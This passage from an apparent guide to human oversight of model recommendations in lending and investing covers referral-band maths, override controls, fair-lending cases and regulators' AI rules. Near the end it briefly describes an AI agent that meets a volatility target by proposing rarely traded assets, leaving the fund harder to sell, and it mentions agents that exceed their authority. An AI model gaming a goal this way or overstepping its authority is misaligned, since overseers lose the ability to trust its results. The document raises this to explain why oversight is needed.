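
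An employee discovered the error in June 2009, and senior managers learned of it that month. A senior official told others to keep quiet about the error and declined to fix it immediately. The firm corrected the code that autumn, but clients did not hear about the error until April 2010. In the meantime, the firm blamed poor results on factors such as market volatility.

The error cost clients about $217 million. Three AXA Rosenberg companies agreed to repay that amount and to pay a $25 million penalty. In September 2011 Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, agreed to pay $2.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither the companies nor Rosenberg admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

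Testing the connection between the two programs before release might have caught the error in 2007. By June 2009, however, the firm lacked a way for the employee to report the error to someone the senior official could not overrule. A firm can provide this with an error log that the risk and compliance departments read directly and that nobody on the model's team can edit or close. Anyone authorized to switch off a model could then act on the report.

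The correction was a material change, and an independent approver should have asked how long the error had been live and whom it had affected. The lender would face the same questions if it found that its online form had been overstating incomes since March. Fixing the form would protect new applicants, but staff would still have to review the loans made since March to find the borrowers who had taken on more debt than they could afford.

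## Reviewing loan recommendations

Once the lender's scorecard is in use, the last sign-off is on the decision about each applicant. Having people carefully review every application would cost too much, so the lender has to choose which ones a case reviewer will see and how the reviewer should assess them.

### What reviewers do in German banks

Züger and colleagues give a detailed account of this work in German consumer lending. They held a roundtable with 13 experts before their interviews. Ten of the 19 people they interviewed worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing.

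The banks' systems followed fixed rules, so the study provides little evidence about how staff handle predictions from machine learning. The interviews show what reviewers do and what influences them, but the researchers did not measure repayment, so the study cannot show whether reviewers decide better than the system.

In these banks, risk analysts decide the yellow-light cases, while front-office staff look out for applicants whose circumstances do not fit the form. One banker recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. The banker would not have expected to make such a loan, but an employee thought the case was reasonable and the bank handled it manually.

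A system can flag a yellow case by itself, but a person has to notice facts for which the system has no field, and an online applicant may never speak to anyone. A lender could add a box where applicants can report anything important about their income that the form leaves out, and send every completed box to a case reviewer.

The interviews also suggest why two reviewers might treat the same file differently. Someone whose bonus depends on the volume of loans has a reason to approve it, while someone judged on the accuracy of forecasts may be more cautious. Staff who fear serious consequences for a mistake may be less willing to go against the recommendation. Some of the experts greatly overestimated what their systems could do, which makes it harder to know when to challenge a recommendation.

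### Which applications to refer

A lender that has default probabilities can calculate where a review is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability of default, *G* the profit on a repaid loan and *L* the loss on a default. Without a reviewer, the lender approves if the expected profit is positive and refuses otherwise, so the model's choice is worth

max(0, (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*)

Now suppose a case reviewer stops a share *s* of the loans that would go bad and passes a share *t* of the good ones. Before the cost of the review, the reviewer's decision is worth

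(1 − *p*)*tG* − *p*(1 − *s*)*L*

The lender earns *G* on the good loans that the reviewer passes and loses *L* on the bad ones that the reviewer fails to stop. Referral pays if this exceeds the value of the model's choice by more than the cost of a review, *c*. For an applicant the model would approve, that means

*psL* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)*G* + *c*

The losses the reviewer prevents must outweigh the cost of the review and the profit on good borrowers turned away by mistake. For an applicant the model would refuse, the condition is

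(1 − *p*)*tG* > *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + *c*

Here the good loans that the reviewer rescues have to pay for the review and for the bad loans that slip through.

At the invented lender, *G* is £1,000 and *L* is £9,000. Assume that reviewers stop half of the bad loans (*s* = 0.5) and pass 80% of the good ones (*t* = 0.8). A review costs £60, including staff time, documents and the business lost when applicants give up waiting. Solving the two conditions gives the limits of the referral band:

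Lower limit = (£200 + £60) ÷ (£200 + £4,500) = 5.5%

Upper limit = (£800 − £60) ÷ (£800 + £4,500) = 14.0%

| Probability of default | Value of the model's choice | Value with a review, after its cost | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £600 (approve) | £528 | −£72 |
| 7% | £300 (approve) | £369 | £69 |
| 10% | £0 (either) | £210 | £210 |
| 13% | £0 (refuse) | £51 | £51 |
| 16% | £0 (refuse) | −£108 | −£108 |

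The band is a little wider than the lender's original 7% to 13%. The head of lending might reasonably keep the original limits, because the extra cases bring in less than £70 each.

The calculation assumes that the probabilities are right. With the scorecard's original calibration, an applicant shown at 5% had an actual risk of about 6.5%, so the lender would have skipped a worthwhile review. The calculation also assumes that all loans are the same size and that reviewers are equally good at every level of risk. In practice, reviewers may do much better with a missing payslip than with a seasonal business.

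Most of all, the result depends on the reviewers' skill. A reviewer who approves 60% of good loans and 60% of bad ones adds nothing except the cost of the review. At a 10% risk, where a review is most valuable, the gain is

£900 × (*s* + *t* − 1) − £60

so *s* and *t* must add up to at least 1.07 for any referral to pay. The assumed figures add up to 1.3. A lender should test that assumption, since *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice.

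### Why some refusals deserve a review anyway

The formula counts only the lender's money. Four in five applicants with a 20% risk of default would repay, yet reviewing their refusals loses the lender money. If the lender valued the harm to each creditworthy person it wrongly refused at £500, the upper limit of the band would rise from 14% to 20%.

Wrong refusals also tend to go unnoticed, because the lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. The lender should therefore review any refusal that an applicant disputes with new information, plus a random sample of the rest. It might sample 50 a month, which would cost £3,000.

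Referring uncertain cases to a loan officer can be unfair if some groups are referred more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen et al., 2025) examines systems that handle uncertain predictions differently from the rest. People from groups with little lending history tend to get uncertain predictions more often, because the model's training data includes fewer borrowers like them. They then wait longer for a decision and depend more on which loan officer they get.

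Human review can deny loans to people who would repay and whom the model alone would approve. If, among these applicants, the lender refers 15% of those with long credit histories and 40% of recent immigrants to reviewers, who wrongly refuse one in five from each group, then review denies loans to 3% of the people with long histories and 8% of the immigrants.

When a case is uncertain, the system can withhold its prediction and leave the reviewer to decide unaided, or it can show the prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues argue that the warning is easier to defend under Britain's Equality Act 2010, which allows a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage only if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Withholding the prediction discards information and puts some applicants through a different process, when the lender could use a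 warning or recalibrate the model instead. But a loan officer might treat a warning as a reason to refuse someone whom the model would have approved. Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether warnings improve decisions in practice.

Their measure of uncertainty, *entropy*, would not suit the invented lender. Entropy is zero when the model predicts one outcome with certainty and reaches its maximum of 1 when default and repayment are equally likely. An applicant with a 10% risk of default has an entropy of 0.47. A rule based on entropy would therefore have reviewers see applicants with a 50% risk, whom the lender should nearly always refuse, before those near its 10% break-even point.

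### When reviewers run short of time

In the half stage of its rollout, the lender uses the new scorecard for half of the monthly applications that fall within the scorecard's approved limits. Suppose 1,800 of them fall between 5.5% and 14.0%, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The lender needs

1,800 × 20 ÷ 60 = 600 hours

but has only 360 hours of reviewers' time for these cases. Sharing the time equally would leave

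360 × 60 ÷ 1,800 = 12 minutes

for each. That might look like a modest cut, but it could wipe out the benefit. Suppose reviewers in a hurry stop 40% of bad loans instead of 50%, and pass 75% of good ones instead of 80%. Even if the cost of a review falls in proportion, from £60 to £36, the lender ends up about £7,000 a month worse off than with no review at all, provided the cases fall evenly across the band.

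Alternatively, the lender can keep reviews at 20 minutes and review fewer people. It has time for 1,080 full reviews and should use them where the gain is largest, between about 7.3% and 12.4%. Reviewing these cases, which are 60% of the total, gains about £159,000 of a possible £189,000 a month, or 84%. The lender automatically approves applicants below 7.3%, and automatically refuses those above 12.4% unless they ask for a review or fall into the random sample.

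The lender gives up the remaining £30,000 a month by not hiring. This figure already allows for the cost of the extra reviews, so the head of lending has a good case for two more reviewers. The need will also grow, because at full use the same band would hold 3,600 cases and take 1,200 hours.

### One review from start to finish

A woman on parental leave applies for a loan of £8,000. The form records her current income of £900 a month, and the model gives her a 12% probability of default. Her application goes to a case reviewer.

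The reviewer first sees the applicant's form, bank statements, payslips and anything she has written in the free-text box. After he types a one-line provisional view, the screen shows the model's prediction of 12%, the main reasons for it and the model's known weaknesses. He still gets the prediction, as Sargeant and colleagues would want, but it is less likely to influence how he reads the documents. This takes longer than showing everything at once. If time is short, the lender could do it for a random fifth of cases and compare those decisions with the rest.

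*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype that shows the reviewer a probability of default, the facts that raised or lowered it, and the relevant passage of the lending policy, each separately on the screen. Tiwari trained the model on older LendingClub loans and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. Before calibration, the predicted default rates were off by an average of 29 percentage points, which would have badly misled a reviewer. Calibration cut the error to about 6 points, which is still large for a lender whose referral band is only 8.5 points wide.

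The prototype's search tool failed to rank the right policy passage first for 2 of 28 test questions, so a reviewer should also be able to open the policy itself. Tiwari tested the combined display on a single applicant, checking that each part was present and valid. This test provides no evidence that reviewers make better decisions with the display.

Next, the reviewer compares the figures that affected the score with the original documents. If a payslip shows £1,900 a month and the form says £900, the reviewer should correct the form and score the application again. This is a correction, not an override, because the first score was based on a wrong figure. The system should still log it, since a loan officer under pressure could otherwise raise the income entered on the form until the application passed.

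In this case, the £900 is accurate, but the form has no field for future pay. A letter from the woman's employer confirms that she will return to work next month on £2,300, so the reviewer approves the loan.

The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a guide for US bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, calls an approval below the cut-off score a *low-side override* and a refusal above it a *high-side override*. These terms are for scores where higher means safer. The woman's loan is a low-side override because her risk is above the 10% break-even point.

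The manual also distinguishes three grounds for an override. An *informational* override is based on information that the score does not include, such as the employer's letter. A *policy* override follows a special rule that management has set for certain applications. An *intuitional* override is based on the reviewer's own judgement.

Informational overrides have the strongest case because the reviewer knows a relevant fact that the model did not have. Reviewers often mistakenly double-count facts already included in the model's estimate. If a missed payment has already raised an applicant's estimated default risk from 6% to 9%, a reviewer who refuses the loan because of that payment penalizes the applicant twice for it.

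Intuition is harder to deal with. A financial researcher told Züger and colleagues that some banks refuse a loan if an employee has a bad feeling about it, even when everything looks good. The researcher said this was more common with property loans than consumer loans. Experienced staff may well notice things that no form records. The lender can allow for this by making reviewers write down what they noticed, such as "She could not name her employer", because a colleague cannot check a "bad feeling".

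Each override then gets a reason code. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, guidance from a company that sells credit scores, advises lenders to get rid of vague codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". The invented lender might use these:

| Reason code | Direction | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed future income | Approve | Employer's letter with salary and start date |
| Debt missing from the credit file | Refuse | Bank statement showing the repayments |
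| Documents conflict | Refuse | Both documents and a note of the applicant's explanation |
| Policy exception | Either | Number of the policy rule |
| Reviewer's observation | Either | What the reviewer noticed, and a second reviewer's agreement |

Reviewers could start using the last code as a new "miscellaneous", so a manager should read those entries every month and create a code for any reason that recurs.

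The lender could also require a second approval for any override outside the referral band and for any loan above the reviewer's delegated authority. The requirement should be the same whether the override approves or refuses the loan. If approving a loan against the model's advice needs a colleague's signature but refusing one needs only a click, a tired reviewer will tend to refuse. The system should choose the second reviewer, since people naturally turn to colleagues who agree with them.

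Finally, the system saves a decision record containing the model's version and prediction, the documents the reviewer opened, his provisional view, the final decision, the reason code and the time he spent. The applicant then gets the offer or refusal, with whatever notice the law requires.

### Monitoring the overrides

The FDIC manual calculates override rates by dividing high-side overrides by the number of applicants above the cut-off score, and low-side overrides by the number below it. It warns that a large volume of exceptions can mean standards are slipping. In its chapter on scoring, the FDIC says that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off, though it accepts a temporary rise while a bank gets used to a new system.

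Within a referral band, however, a high override rate can be a good sign. If reviewers are as skilled as the formula assumes, they will refuse about 22% of the referred applicants below the 10% line and approve about 76% of those above it. About 8% of the people they approve above the line will default, compared with 12% if they approved everyone referred from that side. Overrides should be rare only outside the band, where the model's prediction is far enough from 10% that a reviewer will seldom have good reason to disagree.

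A very low rate also needs attention. The FDIC notes that a lack of exceptions may mean a bank's policy is too vague to break. In the referral band, it may also mean that reviewers are copying the model. If a reviewer's decisions on 200 referred cases all match the 10% line, the lender has spent £12,000 on reviews that changed no decisions.

A lender cannot tell from override rates whether the overrides were right, so it has to track what happens to the loans. Suppose reviewers override the system to approve 200 people with an average predicted risk of 12%, and 14 default instead of the expected 24. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the reviewers can pick out the safer applicants. The loans earn about £60,000 in total, whereas refusing them would have earned nothing.

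High-side overrides leave no such evidence, because the lender never makes the loans. FICO suggests that a lender with many high-side overrides consider approving a small portion of these applicants to see how their loans perform. Over a year, the invented lender might approve 100 applicants whom its reviewers wanted to refuse and whose average predicted risk was 8%. If about eight default, the reviewers have been turning away good customers. If about 17 default, as the assumed level of skill implies, the refusals were justified and the experiment has cost the lender about £70,000.

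Reason codes should stay on a loan's record after the reason has passed. A code for parental leave, for example, should not be deleted to tidy the file when the borrower returns to work. Examiners check whether deleting codes impairs the tracking of exceptions, and validators need the codes to identify loans that a person selected. Loans that reviewers picked from applicants with a predicted default rate of 12% may default at only 8%. A validator who didn't know that reviewers had selected these loans would wrongly conclude that the model overstates risk.

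The newest US guidance, SR 26-2 (text in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*), does not mention overrides. It also excludes fixed-rule systems with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory, a category that could include some traffic-light systems like the German ones.

### When discretion discriminates

A scorecard applies the same rules to every applicant, but overrides can make lending decisions inconsistent. In 1999 Deposit Guaranty National Bank, in Mississippi, agreed to pay $3 million to settle allegations that it had overridden scores along racial lines. According to the Justice Department's *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination* (1999), this was the department's first case alleging discrimination in a loan approval process based partly on a credit score.

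The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* describes how the bank handled scored applications for home improvement loans from January 1995 to April 1998. Loan officers could approve applicants with failing scores and refuse applicants with passing scores. The bank allegedly applied its criteria inconsistently, documented them poorly and did not monitor the decisions adequately. It allegedly refused Black applicants with passing scores more often than similar white applicants, and made fewer exceptions for Black applicants with failing scores.

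From 1995 to 1997, the bank refused 32.0% of Black applicants for home improvement loans and 8.9% of white applicants. These figures alone cannot show whether the bank discriminated, because they do not account for differences in credit history and about a third of the applications were never scored. The OCC provided stronger evidence by comparing applicants who were alike on the other neutral factors the bank used. It concluded that Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be refused. The bank denied the allegations and said that non-discriminatory reasons explained the gap.

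By the time of the settlement, First American National Bank had taken over Deposit Guaranty and changed the process. A central unit made the decisions, senior staff reviewed every refusal, and a committee compared decisions each week. First American also capped the percentage of overrides and let only a few senior managers make exceptions to policy.

If decisions move away from branches, the loan officer who met the applicant may know something that the central unit does not. The invented lender could let front-office staff submit evidence for an override and have a central reviewer decide. If overrides are capped at 5% and reviewers reach the cap by the 20th of the month, an applicant with a strong case on the 21st should not be denied an override for that reason. The lender could instead treat reaching the cap as a trigger for an investigation.

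The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) collects the views of bankers, researchers and campaigners on these controls. Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank wrote that a committee there met weekly to review all mortgage refusals to minority applicants. First American's review of every refusal seems easier to defend, because it gives everybody the same second chance. Dan Immergluck, a longtime fair-lending researcher, warned that a lender could leave discriminatory overrides to its brokers and report almost none of its own. A lender that takes applications from brokers should therefore also compare how the brokers treat similar applicants.

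Lenders still need this kind of monitoring despite the recent change to US credit rules, which removed the "effects test". The government accused Deposit Guaranty of intentional discrimination, and Mondaq advises lenders to focus their compliance programmes on unequal treatment.

The invented lender can test its overrides by comparing applicants with similar predicted risks. Suppose that, among applicants with a predicted risk of 7% to 9%, reviewers refuse 30 of 200 (15%) from one ethnic group and 50 of 200 (25%) from another. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The lender should then read the files, starting with the reason codes that account for most of the gap. If reviewers refuse people from both groups for conflicting documents but telephone only one group for an explanation, the problem is how they apply the code.

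### Company loans and AI-drafted memos

Company loans are larger and vary more than personal loans, so people usually play a bigger part in the decision. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes the usual process at a commercial bank. A scorecard gives the company a preliminary risk rating. A manager then considers all the available information, including the quality of the company's leadership, and sets the final rating, which may be several grades higher or lower than the preliminary one.

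The study trained algorithms to predict the manager's final rating, and the best was right more than 95% of the time. Because the algorithms were trained to predict ratings rather than repayment, their accuracy does not make the manager unnecessary. The study also found that managers seemed to depart from the scorecard less over time, perhaps because the scorecard had improved or because they had come to rely on it.

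*Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) proposes two tests of whether overriding a scorecard's ratings helps. The final ratings should be at least as good as the scorecard's at separating companies that default from those that repay. If most overrides lower the rating, the bank should also investigate whether the scorecard understates the risk of default. Both tests need many overrides, which a bank with a few dozen company loans a year may take a long time to collect.

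AI now also does much of the work before the manager's decision. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), a commentary for lenders' lawyers, describes tools that analyse accounts, flag possible breaches of loan terms and help to draft the credit memo before the committee meets. A bank may give a tool this role without ever formally deciding to. It may buy software to copy figures from company accounts into a standard format, then start using it to draft parts of the memo. Soon the risk ratings change with the software's output, though nobody has updated the credit policy.

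A memo can be accurate and still leave out the judgement that the committee needs. Suppose a bakery chain asks the invented lender for £3 million. Its accounts show a yearly profit of £800,000 before interest, tax and depreciation. The company asks the lender to add back £200,000 of repairs as a one-off cost, and the AI-drafted memo accepts this. The loan is then 3.0 times profit, below the lender's limit of 3.5. Without the adjustment, the loan is 3.75 times profit, and the lender should not make it.

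Every figure in the draft has a source, so checking its claims would reveal no errors. But the banker looks through older accounts and finds similar repair bills in each of the past three years. She removes the adjustment and proposes a loan of £2.8 million, which is 3.5 times profit.

Legal 500 says that a good memo explains why the loan makes sense, which risks matter, how the bank will limit them and why the proposed terms fit. A summary that is "accurate but uninflected, comprehensive but unweighted" may not persuade a committee or an examiner that anyone exercised judgement. The file for the bakery loan could include these entries:

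| Question | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| What did the AI system produce? | The original draft, with its date, the system's version and the ratio of 3.0 |
| What did the banker check? | Repair costs in three years of accounts |
| What did she change, and why? | Removed the £200,000 adjustment, because similar costs recur every year |
| Which risk matters most? | Two supermarkets buy 60% of the bread |
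| How does the loan deal with it? | The lender can demand a review if either supermarket leaves |
| Who decided? | The committee's names, the vote and any dissent |

The lender should keep the system's draft as well as the final memo, because the difference between them is the best evidence of what the banker contributed. If she changed nothing in 30 memos in a row, either the system is very good or she has stopped checking. The head of lending could find out which by asking a colleague to write a few of the memos from the original documents.

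If all five members of a loan committee read the same draft recommendation and none opens the borrower's accounts, they can all miss repair bills that the draft leaves out. One member should read the accounts before the draft, and members should take turns doing this so that they all keep the skill.

AI systems may also monitor the company after the lender has made the loan, and their alerts need a human decision too. Legal 500 warns that these alerts create a dated record of what the lender could have known. If a system reports in March that the bakery's sales have fallen by 15% and nobody responds until September, the lender may have to explain the delay in a lawsuit or a bankruptcy. An alert does not by itself oblige the lender to act, but someone should be responsible for reading it and recording the lender's decision. The lender should also limit the number of alerts to what its staff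 can handle, or they will start to ignore serious ones.

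## Approving investment recommendations

Investment approvals vary more than loan approvals. A portfolio manager can usually sell a listed share within weeks of buying it, while a committee that buys part of a private company may have to keep it for years. A financial adviser recommends an investment that somebody else pays for.

| Setting | What the person approves | Who signs | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
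| Fund | Which share to buy or sell, how much and how fast | Portfolio manager, or someone more senior above her delegated authority | Minutes to a few days |
| Large or hard-to-sell investment | The price, the contract terms and a plan for selling later | Investment committee | Weeks or months |
| Client advice | A product that fits one person's needs | Adviser, on the firm's behalf; the client then accepts or declines | Same day to a few weeks |

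### An £8 million purchase

The invented fund's model recommends putting 4% of the fund, or £8 million, into a company that makes machine parts. The model forecasts that the shares will beat the market by 3 percentage points over the next three months. The portfolio manager can approve purchases of only up to £5 million, so the manager checks the proposal and then the chief investment officer has to sign it.

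She starts with the thesis, the reason the shares should do well. The model ranks the company highly because analysts have raised their profit estimates. If the extra profit came from selling a factory, it would not recur and she would reject the recommendation. The accounts show that it comes from new orders, so the thesis holds.

Next she checks liquidity, which is how easily the fund can trade the shares without moving their price. About £2 million of them change hands each day, and the fund limits itself to 20% of that:

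£2 million × 20% = £400,000 a day

£8 million ÷ £400,000 = 20 trading days

Selling takes another 20 days. Three months contain about 63 trading days, so if the fund wants to be out when the forecast ends, it has to start selling on day 44. It then holds each day's batch for only 43 days. If the shares gain on the market at a steady pace, the fund earns 43/63 of the forecast 3 points. Suppose that buying and selling each cost 0.5% in fees, taxes and price movements. The manager can then compare the proposal with a position half the size:

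| | £8 million | £4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Days to buy, and again to sell | 20 | 10 |
| Days the fund holds each batch | 43 | 53 |
| Expected lead over the market | £164,000 | £101,000 |
| Trading costs | £80,000 | £40,000 |
| Expected gain after costs | £84,000 | £61,000 |

The second £4 million adds only £23,000 to the expected gain but doubles the loss if the shares fall. The larger position also takes longer to sell, and the fund would need 40 days if bad news halved the trading volume.

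The third check is concentration. The fund already has £14 million in a battery maker and a software company that both depend on one carmaker, which also buys 40% of the machine parts. The full purchase would raise the amount exposed to that carmaker's orders to £22 million, or 11% of the fund. A limit on each industry would not catch this, because the three companies are in different industries.

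Finally, the manager checks the mandate, the fund's agreement with its investors about what it may hold. Suppose it allows up to 5% in one company and up to 10% in shares that would take more than ten trading days to sell. The fund already has £15 million in such shares, so another £8 million would bring the total to £23 million, or 11.5%. The £4 million position takes exactly ten days to sell, so it doesn't count towards the 10% limit.

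A purchase can also breach the mandate later. If investors withdraw £60 million and the manager raises the cash by selling shares that are easier to trade, an £8 million holding rises from 4% to 5.7% of the fund.

The manager therefore refuses the £8 million position and buys £4 million, even though she believes the forecast. She can sign for the smaller purchase herself, but her limit should apply to the fund's total holding in a company. Otherwise, she could buy another £4 million next month without asking the chief investment officer.

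Software can check the numerical limits before each order, and the program that splits the order into batches may need its own authorisation. The risk team should estimate how long a sale would take, since a manager who wants to buy has a reason to assume busy markets and a quick sale. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA launches common supervisory action with NCAs on risk management function* (2026), European regulators are reviewing EU fund managers through 2026 and 2027, focusing on how effective, independent and expert their risk functions are.

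### Committees and AI-written research

Suppose the fund is also allowed to invest in a few private companies, and an AI research writer recommends paying £6 million for 10% of a hospital software firm. The fund probably can't sell the stake for five years, so its five-member investment committee takes six weeks to decide.

Investment research is already a common use of AI. IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, found in its consultation report *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) that firms increasingly used AI to support decisions in research, trading and automated advice. The risks that respondents cited most often included interactions between people and AI systems. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports in its guidance *GenAI* that its members use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them.

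An analyst should trace every claim that the price depends on back to its original source. For the software firm, the report says that customers renew 95% of their contracts each year and cites three news articles. All three repeat one company press release, so the claim has a single source, written by the seller. The analyst asks for the contract list and finds that 95% is the renewal rate by number of contracts. The rate by value is only 80%, because the hospitals that leave tend to be large.

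That difference changes what the company is worth. Its existing customers pay £20 million a year. After five years at each renewal rate, and ignoring new sales and price rises, they would pay

£20 million × 0.95⁵ = £15.5 million

£20 million × 0.80⁵ = £6.6 million

The research writer had copied a true figure correctly. Someone who checked only whether the figure matched its citation would have passed it.

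The committee also needs an independent case against the purchase. A second analyst should write it from the contracts and accounts, before reading the AI-written report, and should say what evidence would change the conclusion. For example, the analyst might oppose the purchase unless customers renew at least 90% of contracts by value. This takes perhaps a week, which is reasonable when the fund is investing £6 million that it can't get back quickly.

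Having the research writer produce the opposing case too takes little effort and may turn up a risk that people have missed. But if it writes both documents from the same retrieved articles, both will omit the large hospitals that left. A language model can also produce a fluent case against almost any investment, good or bad, so the committee learns little from the fact that one exists.

Before seeing the system's recommendation, each member of the investment committee should privately record their vote, the highest price they would pay and their main reason. If five members are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right about 68% of the time. But if three of them adopt the recommendation of a system that is also right 60% of the time, the other two can't outvote them, so the committee is right only 60% of the time.

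Members can still change their votes afterwards, but should note which fact persuaded them. "The system found a lawsuit I had missed" is a good reason. If members often switch without giving one, the chair knows the committee is deferring to the system. But people can become attached to a view once they have written it down, so the first votes should stay private until after the discussion.

A portfolio manager who makes several trades a day has no time to check every AI recommendation thoroughly. She could record her own view before seeing the AI's recommendation on one trade in ten, and have a colleague argue against only the largest positions.

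### Advice to a client

An adviser has to match an investment to a particular person. Suppose a retired client has £60,000 in savings and needs £20,000 next year to replace a roof. The advice firm's system recommends putting £50,000 into a property fund that investors can't leave for five years. Even if the forecast for the fund is excellent, the client would be £10,000 short for the roof.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a *suitability* assessment before a firm gives personal advice. The firm must ask about the client's knowledge, experience, finances and goals, including how much they could afford to lose and how much risk they are willing to take. It may recommend only investments that suit the client based on those answers, and it must explain in writing to a retail client how the advice suits them.

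In the United States, the duty depends on who gives the advice. Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, covers brokers who recommend securities to retail customers. When making a recommendation, a broker must act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interests first. The broker must understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis to believe it is in that customer's best interest. The rule also requires brokers to disclose important facts about the relationship and deal with conflicts of interest.

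Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, made up of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, that lasts throughout the relationship. If a client loses a pension six months after buying a fund, an adviser hired to manage the savings continuously has to consider whether the fund still fits. A broker who made a single recommendation generally has no duty under Regulation Best Interest to revisit it, unless the broker agreed to monitor the account.

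Models can make conflicts of interest harder to see. Suppose two similar funds charge 1.5% and 0.5% a year, and the firm earns more from the expensive one. A client who invests £40,000 in the expensive fund would pay £600 a year instead of £200. If developers trained the model on what past clients bought, it may have learned to recommend the expensive fund because the firm's advisers used to promote it. The adviser should see the cheaper alternatives next to the recommendation, along with what the firm earns from each fund.

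These duties stay with the firm because the law places them on whoever gives the advice, and the client has no relationship with the software. Under the EU's detailed rules, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. The same applies to tools bought from suppliers, which are now common. Lewis Silkin reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the 2026 British survey considered highly material.

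The duties also limit how quickly a firm can act on a recommendation. If the model recommends that 1,200 clients switch funds and each suitability check takes 30 minutes, the checks will take 600 hours, or two weeks for ten advisers who can each spare six hours a day. Having one senior person sign off on the whole batch would be faster, but that person would be approving the fund without considering the individual clients. The firm could use software to find clients whose circumstances have changed or who will soon need their money, and have advisers start with them.

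### What regulators ask of human reviewers

Hong Kong has one of the most specific requirements. On 12 November 2024, its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular on generative AI language models, effective immediately. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) explains that the SFC generally considers it high-risk to use these models to give investors or clients investment recommendations, advice or research. A person must check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The firm remains accountable for the output whatever precautions it takes.

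The circular also requires firms to test whether differently worded prompts with the same meaning produce different answers. An advice firm could describe each of 50 invented clients in two ways and count how often the recommended product changes. Firms have to keep testing and monitoring high-risk uses after release, even with a human reviewer.

Checking a report's facts is a lower standard than assessing whether its recommendation suits the client. A report could state the property fund's five-year lock-in, fees and past returns correctly and yet recommend it to the client with the leaking roof. A firm that met the SFC's requirement for human review would still have to assess suitability separately. The circular also covers only language models, so it would not apply to the fund's numerical ranking. A research report that the fund used only internally would not match the SFC's examples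 of high-risk uses, though that list is not exhaustive.

Checking every output is not always practical. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* gives the example of software that monitors staff communications. AI agents are also hard to check because they take many steps before producing a result. In November 2026 the SFC's chief executive, Julia Leung, said that human review of every intermediate step was unrealistic, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). The SFC plans principles-based guidance that would keep people accountable throughout the process. Of the 20 large financial firms it surveyed in July and August, 30% already used agents and another 25% were testing them. The Standard's *AI cannot replace human accountability in financial advice* reports that the firms named meaningful human oversight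 as one of their main challenges.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulation internationally. Its final guidance in October called on firms to define when an AI agent must ask a person for approval, based on the risks of each use, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). For example, a fund could let a research agent search and summarise freely but require approval before it changes which companies it compares, contacts anyone outside the firm or prepares an order.

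The FSB also dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. For example, a fund might tell an agent to reduce the daily swings in the fund's reported value. The agent could propose assets that seldom trade, since their recorded prices hardly move. The fund would look safer, but its assets would be harder to sell. A person who knew why the fund wanted less risk would probably see the problem, but a reviewer who checked only whether the agent had met its target would miss it.

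FINRA's approach is less prescriptive. Its existing rules, including Rule 3110, apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business. FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used and when, and having people review the outputs. The risks it tells firms to consider include agents that act without human approval or exceed their authority. A firm can choose other controls, but would find it hard to show that a recommendation had a reasonable basis without knowing which model produced it.

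In Europe, ESMA has likewise applied existing law. Its May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services covers firms' duties under MiFID II. CMS's *ESMA issues first formal guidance on use of AI* describes the statement as ESMA's first formal guidance on the subject. National Technology News' *ESMA issues first AI guardrails for banks amid booming adoption* reports that boards can't give up their responsibility when a firm uses AI. ESMA also warned that both firms and clients might rely on AI too much, according to Markets Media. A client's consent is therefore weak evidence that a recommendation was sound, because the client may have trusted the same output as the adviser.

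In 2027, ESMA and national regulators will examine how investment firms use AI in practice. Teleborsa's *L'ESMA e le autorità nazionali esamineranno l'uso dell'AI nei servizi di investimento* (2026) reports that the review, announced on 1 December, covers tools that support investment decisions as well as chatbots for clients. Regulators will look at who is responsible for each tool and its output, how firms approve new uses, and whether human oversight is adequate. They will also ask about publicly available AI tools, so firms should check whether their advisers paste clients' details into unapproved chatbots.

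Many firms may have few AI recommendations to approve yet. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports that 53% of investment firms and investment managers had no AI use in operation or development.

IOSCO's report of 25 May 2026 provides a toolkit for regulators, including sample questions about governance, suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The toolkit is not binding. It covers every type of AI system, so a regulator could use it to ask about both the fund's ranking model and its research writer. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) adds that IOSCO has published a separate extract for use in inspections.

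### Why returns are a poor test of an approval

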